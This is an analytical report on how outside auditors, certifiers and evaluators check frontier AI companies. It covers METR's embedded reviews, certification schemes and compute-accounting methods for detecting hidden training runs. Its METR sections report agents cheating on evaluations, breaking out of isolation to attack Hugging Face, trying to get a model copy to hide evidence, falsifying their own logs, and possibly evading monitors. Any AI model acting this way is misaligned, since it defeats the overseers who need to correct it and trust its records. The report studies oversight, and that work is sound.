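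METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR based this judgement partly on the work of one of its researchers, who tested Anthropic's systems from the inside.

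Some of this would have been very hard to learn from outside the companies. They told METR about incidents they had not made public. They also shared information about the design of their models, from which METR concluded that none of the strongest models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That makes people who monitor the written reasoning more likely to notice a plot. METR had only the companies' word for other claims, such as that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

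METR discloses what the companies could keep out of the report. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether more than four began the exercise. Those that stayed could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. The companies could not veto the final report, but they saw a draft a week before publication.

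METR also held back by choice, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability. METR stands by its conclusions, and this restraint probably didn't reverse any of them. But a customer or insurer can't use the report to find out which of the four companies has the weakest controls.

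### Before a release and after an incident

In June 2026, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR more conventional access. METR received the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

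The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art, but it based this on test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. Even an evaluator with deep access to a model can therefore end up depending on the developer's own measurements if the evaluator's test breaks down.

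OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour that its internal monitoring had found, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that the company had caught and disclosed this behaviour. But it warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to evade the monitors, and that a traditional pre-release test could not show whether it had. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

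Weeks later, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an incident. In July, agents taking a hacking test at the company found a way to exchange messages, though they were meant to be isolated from each other. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

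About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had tested in June. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have provided little information about the research model.

The investigators got better evidence over repeated visits. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, and on the third they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript showing an agent writing each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An accounting firm might check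 for missing transactions in much the same way.

Two problems were specific to AI. Some agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The investigators found only small and obvious cases, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. Logs are weaker evidence when the system under investigation can tamper with them.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

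OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. They also could not follow up a researcher's suggestion that training agents to collaborate might explain why they joined in. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30. The public report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training and controls allowed it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators looking for root causes to be able to rerun the models involved and search the training data, as well as read full transcripts and interview staff.

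Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company now wants outside groups to agree to certain safe working methods if they test its unreleased models with weakened cyber protections, because the incidents it had reported took place in third parties' environments.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest documented stay inside a company was at Anthropic and ended on 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. About two and a half full-time staff worked on the project over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes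 that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It very tentatively attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were about 1.3 or 3 times. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Because the estimate varies this much with the method, other researchers would need the underlying data to judge it.

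METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Anthropic had made only small cuts to its own report in 2025, so giving the evaluator longer access did not bring the public more evidence.

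The access let METR compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it had published. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

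The wording mattered because the company was close to its own early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less basis for saying so.

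This engagement had several features of an AAL-2 audit, including months of work, interviews and records of chip use. But METR examined only one question about Anthropic, and its conclusion doesn't extend to the company's other safety claims.

### The gap that Anthropic found itself

The same August report revealed a failure that none of METR's published reviews had mentioned. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access.

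A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages, so Anthropic could look for misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

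Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. That may well be right, but outsiders have only the company's account of a search that one of its own models carried out. The company also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist, and it raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms.

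METR completed its October 2025 and March 2026 reviews and collected evidence for the Frontier Risk Report while the gap was open, but it was not in a position to see the gap. Both reviews were about sabotage by a model, and Anthropic's 2025 report explicitly excluded help for novices making biological weapons. The Frontier Risk Report was about rogue agents. METR's May 2026 review examined only the section of the February report on automated research. No item on METR's 2025 checklist covered whether the filters ran on every route to the models.

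A biosecurity specialist could easily have missed the gap too. Someone testing the public product would have found the filters working. Someone reviewing flagged messages would have found none from the contractor platforms, because the system did not record any. Checking each statement in the February report would not have revealed the gap either, since the report left out the platforms. The auditor would have needed to list every route by which people reached the models, using a separate source such as usage records, and then test the filters on each one. This is the same completeness problem, but with routes rather than models. With 133 million exchanges, the contractor platforms would probably have stood out in the usage records.

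An outsider did help expose another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to look for omissions in the August report. The model criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. This disclosure is useful, but a company's own model is not an independent reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next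 Web wrote about the gap in August.

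## What do accounting firms, certifiers and consultancies see?

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms resulted from a failure of internal controls, the rules and checks a company uses to make sure things happen as intended. Accounting firms and certifiers examine such controls. One certifier, Schellman, certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025, four months before the filtering gap opened. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate independent validation of a framework that included rigorous testing and monitoring.

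Schellman may still have done its job properly. The standard it used, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, and a certifier can confirm that a monitoring process exists without testing every filter on every route to the models.

### How an assurance engagement runs

Suppose Company A hires an accounting firm to report on its claim that it safety-tested every release in 2026. Under ISAE 3000, the company and the firm first agree on the claim and the criteria. The criteria might require that, before launch, each release has a named set of tests, a written result and a sign-off from someone outside the product team. The firm then finds out how releases happen in practice and where a step could fail, for example when an engineer rushes out a fix at night. It chooses procedures to match those risks and follows up anything odd. Before giving its conclusion, it has management confirm in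 writing that the company has disclosed everything relevant.

Auditors can follow ISAE 3000 for the procedure, but they need criteria from another source. Rödl & Partner's *IT Audit, IT Assurance & AI* describes how auditors in Germany combine it with C5, a set of cloud security requirements from the federal cybersecurity office. For AI, the German institute of auditors, IDW, issued PS 861 in March 2023. Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* presents it as a source of criteria for auditing AI systems uniformly. American accountants issue SOC 2 reports on service companies' information systems, using criteria from their professional body, the AICPA.

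The table compares these with ISO/IEC 42001 and with AIUC-1, a new certificate for AI agents. The parts it lists for PS 861 come from Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business*.

| Work | Subject | Typical evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 engagement | Any claim for which suitable criteria exist | Policies, logs, interviews, repeated tests | An opinion, or a statement that the auditor found no problem |
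| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy | Access lists, records of software changes, monitoring logs | A detailed report, usually for customers only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | Policies, risk assessments, assigned roles, internal audits, corrections of past failures | A certificate |
| IDW PS 861 | An AI system's governance, data, algorithms and models, application, and IT | Records and tests for each part | An auditor's report |
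| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | Policies, production code, settings, logs and attacks on the agent | A certificate |

A company can do well under one scheme and badly under another. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, but its draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), so reports issued before then will use the existing criteria.

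### Good design, poor operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because staff don't follow it. Suppose Company A's software is meant to block any release that lacks a test sign-off. To check the design, the auditor reads the rule, follows one release through the software and asks whether anyone can bypass the block. To check that the control worked in practice, the auditor needs evidence from the whole year, such as the sign-offs for a sample of releases and a log of every bypass.

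In SOC 2, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months. IDW's general standard for IT audits similarly separates the appropriateness of controls from their effectiveness, according to Rödl & Partner's *IDW PS 860*. BSI, the cybersecurity office behind C5, says that auditors of German critical infrastructure who follow a related IDW guideline test samples only when they examine effectiveness. A report marked "Type 1" or "appropriateness" therefore gives no assurance that staff followed the rules all year.

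Operating a badly designed control well doesn't make it effective either. If Company A's safety test is too easy, every release could have a perfect sign-off and still be dangerous. Judging by Anthropic's account, the contractor gap was mostly a design problem, because nothing ensured that the filters covered every route to the models.

Even a good test of operation can miss a lot. Suppose Company A made 200 releases during the year and skipped the safety check on ten of them. The auditor picks 25 releases at random. The chance that the first of the ten bad releases falls outside the sample is 175 in 200. If it does, the chance that the second does too is 174 in 199, and so on for all ten:

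175/200 × 174/199 × … × 166/191 ≈ 0.25

The auditor therefore has about a 25% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though Company A skipped the check on one release in twenty. A sample of 60 would reduce that chance to less than 3%. But if Company A had skipped the check on only one release, the sample of 25 would miss that release 87.5% of the time.

Financial auditors can usually accept that a sample will miss some errors, because one wrong invoice rarely has much effect on a large company's accounts. But one untested AI release could matter more than all the others combined if it was the company's most capable model. An auditor should therefore check every release of a major new model and sample only the minor updates.

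It may also become normal for auditors to check every record instead of a sample. KPMG is moving in that direction, according to Alkan, a journalist writing for the accountancy body ACCA, and EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year. A list of 200 releases is tiny by comparison, but checking all of them wouldn't uncover a model that Company A had left off the list.

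### Testing the agent as well as the paperwork

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, combines an accountant's review of records with an evaluator's attacks on the system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The certification has more than 50 controls, covering everything from data privacy to societal harm, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

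The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and helps the client fix them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An outside auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor collects operational, legal, governance and technical evidence and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba says the auditor must also review the live product's code, settings and logs.

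Testing a live agent gives better evidence than a policy document. The agent's settings and logs can show whether a safeguard is switched on, and an attack can show whether the safeguard works. The tests recur at least quarterly, according to Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that holds the certificate. This gives the auditor some protection against configuration drift, though an agent can change many times in three months.

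The number of tests is easy to overrate. KPMG (2026) reported that one of its own agents went through more than 900 tests, but not how many the agent failed at first or how serious those failures were. The tests also covered several risks, so only some of them checked for each one, and they could easily have missed rare failures.

The client also chooses what the certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can choose which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. A customer who buys a different version of the agent could easily believe that the certificate applies to it. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in safety and society, the two of the six areas where readers might most want to see tests.

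Zeltser is most concerned that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The client also picks and pays the auditor, which competes with other firms for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because their insurance would have to pay when a certified agent failed.

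Their argument has some force, but it covers only losses that lead to insurance claims. A harm to the public that no customer can claim for would cost AIUC little. The company is also linked to a frontier developer, as Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann is among its early investors (Fortune, 2025). This matters little when AIUC certifies an accounting agent, but AIUC would need to disclose the link prominently if it certified one of Anthropic's products.

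The AICPA has partnered with AIUC, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Their joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai. In principle, an accountant could examine who can change the live system while testers attack the agent running on it. The offering is still in a pilot phase. A full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. Neither half is meant to establish how a developer trained the underlying model.

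### Certificates without findings

Outsiders usually learn that a company passed an audit, but very little about what the auditor found. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, shows the name of the standard, a general description of it and a date in October 2025, but no findings. By that date, the contractor platforms had been running without filters for about five months.

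Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center. The certificate shows who certified the company and under which standard, but not how many records the certifier sampled or what it asked the company to correct. METR's reviews of Anthropic covered much less of the company but gave readers the reviewers' objections and reasons.

The public has learned of AIUC-1 certificates in much the same way. The accounting software company BlackLine said in November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). An announcement like this is evidence that the certificate exists. Customers may be able to get the full report under a confidentiality agreement. They should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

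The rules for certifiers are also new. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Anthropic got its certificate six months earlier, so Schellman did the first audit before these AI-specific rules were final. Schellman was already supervised, however, through its accreditation by the American accreditation board ANAB.

The largest accounting firms have announced many AI assurance services but published few results. In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch such services (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). The next month, PwC UK launched "Assurance for AI", which includes formal independent assurance over "relevant AI controls" (PwC UK, 2025). KPMG has also announced attestation services (Bramwell, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*).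 None of the four firms appears to have published an assurance conclusion on a frontier model. Clients often commission these reports for their own use or for a few customers, so the firms may have done more work in private.

PwC UK's wording is narrower than a promise that the AI works. For example, a firm can test whether a company reviewed a chatbot's errors each month without promising that the chatbot will answer correctly tomorrow. EY's UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. He cited the firm's liability if the product failed, and the fact that models change over time and react differently to the same situation. His remark is eighteen months old, but Alkan's 2026 article still describes attestation and certification of AI as something the firms will reach "in time".

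Kissin found that "assurance" can mean light-touch advice or a check against one law, so a buyer can't tell from the word alone which of these services is for sale. British government research suggested that AI developers themselves supplied most of the assurance in the UK. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Accounting Bodies Call on Firms to Check AI Systems* (2025) reports that EY and ACCA have urged companies to check technical performance, governance and legal compliance, but a buyer could pay for a check of any one of these and learn nothing about the other two.

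### What the financial audit reveals

Nearly every large AI company also has a financial auditor, who judges whether its accounts fairly represent its finances but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. The AICPA's October 2026 guidance on AI in these audits covers how companies use AI in financial reporting and how auditors use it in their own work (Bacudo 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An auditor following it would ask, for example, whether an AI tool had recorded sales correctly, but not whether the company had tested its latest model for hacking skills.

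Still, training and running AI costs so much money that the accounts contain useful traces of both.

| Financial record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip invoices and the list of assets | How many chips the company owns, when they arrived and where they are | Which jobs they ran, and how often they sat idle |
| Cloud contracts and bills | Suppliers, locations, reserved capacity and sometimes hours of use | Whether those hours went on training, research or serving customers |
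| Capitalised development costs | Named projects, budgets, dates and abandoned work | Research that the company recorded as an ordinary expense |
| Invoices from data suppliers and contractors | Who supplied training data, rated answers or tested models | What the data contained, and how good the tests were |

A company capitalises a cost when it records the spending as an asset and spreads it over several years, instead of counting it as an expense immediately. To justify this, it has to show the auditor what it is building and why it expects to benefit, which can produce a helpful list of projects. But accounting rules require companies to record much of their research as an immediate expense, so a large experimental training run might never appear on the list.

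Financial accounts also don't show what a company's chips were used for. The company normally spreads the cost of its chips evenly over their expected life, so the yearly charge is the same whether a chip trains a dangerous model, answers customers' questions or sits unused. Electricity bills may show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was running. Only technical records can connect the spending to a particular training run.

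Financial records are most useful for finding what a company has left out. Suppose Company A gives a safety auditor records for three data centres, but its accounts show payments to a fourth. The safety auditor can then ask about the fourth. Invoices are also harder to fake than internal memos, because the supplier has its own copy and can confirm it to a financial auditor. At Anthropic, an auditor looking for every group with access to the models would probably have found the unfiltered platforms through payments to the vendors that supplied contractors.

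Financial audits can catch less at companies this large, because auditors look for errors big enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. Suppose Company A spends $10 billion a year on computing and its auditor sets that threshold at $100 million. If the company wrongly recorded a $20 million training run as a cost of serving customers, the auditor might have no reason to pursue it, even if the run produced a model with new and dangerous abilities.

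Some of a company's computing may barely appear in its accounts, for example if a partner owns the data centre or a cloud supplier provides capacity in return for shares. A financial auditor would normally ask about large deals like these, but the partner or supplier would probably hold the detailed usage records. The annual audit also ends months after some of the computing took place.

A financial auditor who notices something odd generally can't pass it to an outside safety evaluator, because client information is confidential. Company A could solve this by authorising the two to share specified records. Without that permission, one firm may know about the fourth data centre while another certifies a list that omits it.

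### What consultants learn from installing AI

A consultancy that installs an AI agent at a bank can see the deployment more closely than almost anyone else outside the bank. Unlike a technical evaluator who tests the same model in a laboratory, it learns which model the bank bought, what the system prompt contains, which databases the agent can open and what the agent is allowed to do without approval. It may also watch the agent fail in a pilot and see which staff ignore the safeguards.

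The consultancy learns much less about how the developer built the model. Developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to Journal of Accountancy, so the consultancy usually has to rely on product documents, its own tests and what the developer tells its customers. Its knowledge also goes out of date after the project ends because of configuration drift.

Accounting firms already offer risk assessments and test whether AI systems meet performance criteria, according to a joint study by the AICPA and CPA Canada reported in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. This work gives a firm practical knowledge that would help in an audit, but the firm may also have recommended the controls it is later asked to audit.

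Confidentiality limits what a consultancy can share about what it sees at a client. Suppose it sees the same agent leak customer records at three banks. It can tell each bank about that bank's leak, and it may be able to warn a fourth in general terms if it doesn't identify the others. It would normally need the banks' permission to give the logs to the agent's developer or an outside auditor. The law may sometimes require disclosure to an authority, but an ordinary consulting contract doesn't oblige the consultancy to act on the public's behalf. A bank that wants the consultancy's records available for a later audit should put this in the contract before work starts.

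Instead, the public often gets surveys. Alkan cites a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders, 78% of whom lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Grant Thornton sells AI advice and is also an AIUC-1 auditor, so it gains if executives feel unprepared. Alkan doesn't explain how the firm chose its respondents, and an executive could lack "full confidence" but still expect to pass. The survey is better read as marketing than as a measurement of how well companies control AI.

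Consultancies also make money by helping developers sell AI. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Nine months later Anthropic chose Accenture for its first step towards embedding outside evaluators. PwC announced in 2024 that it would resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and it now also sells assurance over AI. KPMG developed its AI assurance services with what it calls its "technology alliance partners". The terms of these deals may have since changed.

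An alliance can improve a consultancy's work by giving its staff training and technical contacts that an outsider may lack. But it also gives the firm a reason to protect the product's reputation. If Accenture found a serious flaw in Claude, publishing it could hurt both Anthropic and Accenture's own business of installing Claude for clients. Accenture wouldn't necessarily hide the flaw, but readers need to know how much the alliance is worth to the firm, who can edit the findings and whether the evaluators' pay depends on sales.

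PwC UK describes its assurance work as distinct from its advisory services. Separate teams would reduce the conflict of interest, but both teams would still belong to a firm that earns money from AI adoption. Professional independence rules restrict some combinations of work for the same client, but much of consulting falls outside them. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, which seems like a minimum. Schellman presents itself as an assessor only, and so avoids reviewing its own advice, but it still depends on fees from the companies it certifies.

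Developers are moving into consulting too. Anthropic has announced that it is building an enterprise AI services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. If that company installs Claude for clients, its staff could learn a lot about how they use it, including failures that Anthropic would not see in its own tests. A client that wanted an independent opinion of Claude would have to hire someone else.

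## Can an auditor establish how a model was trained?

Chip invoices and cloud bills can show an auditor how much computing a company bought, but not what the company did with it. A developer's account of a training run usually covers how much computing and which data it used, and often implies that the company trained nothing else of that size. Checking such an account requires technical evidence, and many of the methods for gathering it come from research on international agreements, where one government must check whether another is cheating. The two highest AI Assurance Levels require such methods, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged those levels not yet feasible.

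*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that a company produced its models and their outputs in the way it declares, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, that the company's known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. Looking for hidden data centres is mostly a job for governments, but a private auditor could attempt the other three tasks at a cooperative company.

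### The size of a large training run

Regulators measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

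Suppose Company A says it used 10^26 operations. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 40% of that speed. Assume also that a chip costs $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Then the run would need:

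- **Chip time:** 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
- **Duration on 100,000 chips:** about 694 hours, or 29 days
- **Cost:** about $139 million
- **Electricity:** about 97 GWh

An auditor can use these figures to catch a company that exaggerates. With only 10 million chip-hours, for example, Company A could not have reached 10^26 operations even at the H100's top speed. Understatement is a bigger worry for safety and harder to catch, because a company with enough chips for the run it reported may also have used them for another run.

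### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is a way to show that a company did not secretly carry out a large training run. The auditor works out how many chips the company had and for how long, gets a list of every job, and checks that the jobs were what the company says they were. The auditor then subtracts the computation those jobs used from the amount the chips could have done, and any remainder needs an explanation.

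*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's use to the US export control agency, or to accredited auditors, twice a year. It gives this formula:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Allocation logs and bills can show how many chips were used and for how long. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached, is harder to establish, and even small errors in it matter. If the company reports 40% when the true figure is 42%, the compute total will be about 5% too low.

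Running all year at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations. A 5% error in accounting for them could hide 6.3 × 10^25 operations, about six times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the auditor would have to explain all but 0.8% of the year's use, or all but 0.08% for a fleet of a million chips.

Honest companies will have unexplained remainders too. Chips sit idle or break down, engineers restart failed jobs, and training software often repeats calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The auditor and the company therefore have to agree whether to count the operations the model needed or the ones the chips performed.

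Compute that an auditor cannot account for limits what the auditor can conclude, though it is not evidence of a secret training run. A useful audit report would give the size of the largest run that this compute could have supported, rather than only stating that the auditor found no undisclosed training.

Some important work uses too little computing for this method to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations. That many operations is less than a millionth of the 100,000-chip fleet's yearly use.

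### What electricity use can reveal

An auditor can't tell from cloud and electricity bills whether computing was used to train a model or serve users, because both use the same chips and power. Electricity bills aren't even a good measure of how much computing took place.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect electricity meter would fail to rule out. The energy that an operation takes varies with the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, and the meter shows none of these. The auditor has to allow for the possibility that the declared work was energy-hungry, which leaves room for other work if it wasn't. In simplified form:

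maximum hidden work = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest possible energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the chips had free. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put a cautious upper limit on the work the meter could miss, at 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. They also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when they assumed that the auditor could rerun the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions. If that fraction held for 100,000 H100s over a year, the hidden work could still reach about 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

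The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Serving users has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly. Researchers have tested several ways to detect the difference. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to flag anything that didn't look like the declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

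| Study | Evidence | Ordinary training | Deliberately disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine chip models | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest unfamiliar workloads |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% of workloads classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
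| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged; all 188 episodes hidden among declared work detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day, against the strongest disguise |

These are strong results for a young field, but false alarms could make the methods hard to use at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, an auditor watching 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One meter for the whole building would raise far fewer, but Kimpson and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Some other kinds of computing also have a similar rhythm.

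Each method also depends on conditions the auditor would have to secure. Built-in sensors are useful only if the company can't alter their readings. A probe requires physical access, and probably continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson's method compares against a recording of the permitted work, which must be complete and genuine. If the recording is incomplete or falsified, the method can miss training without warning. Even a perfect detector would show only that training took place, not which model the company trained or on what data.

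### Logs that the company can't rewrite

To find out how a company trained a model, an auditor needs records from the time of the run and some assurance that nobody has changed them since. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. If the company gives the auditor a hash of each checkpoint during training, the auditor can later confirm that the checkpoints haven't changed. A digital signature adds evidence of which person or machine produced a record. But the company could still sign a false entry or leave a job out of the records.

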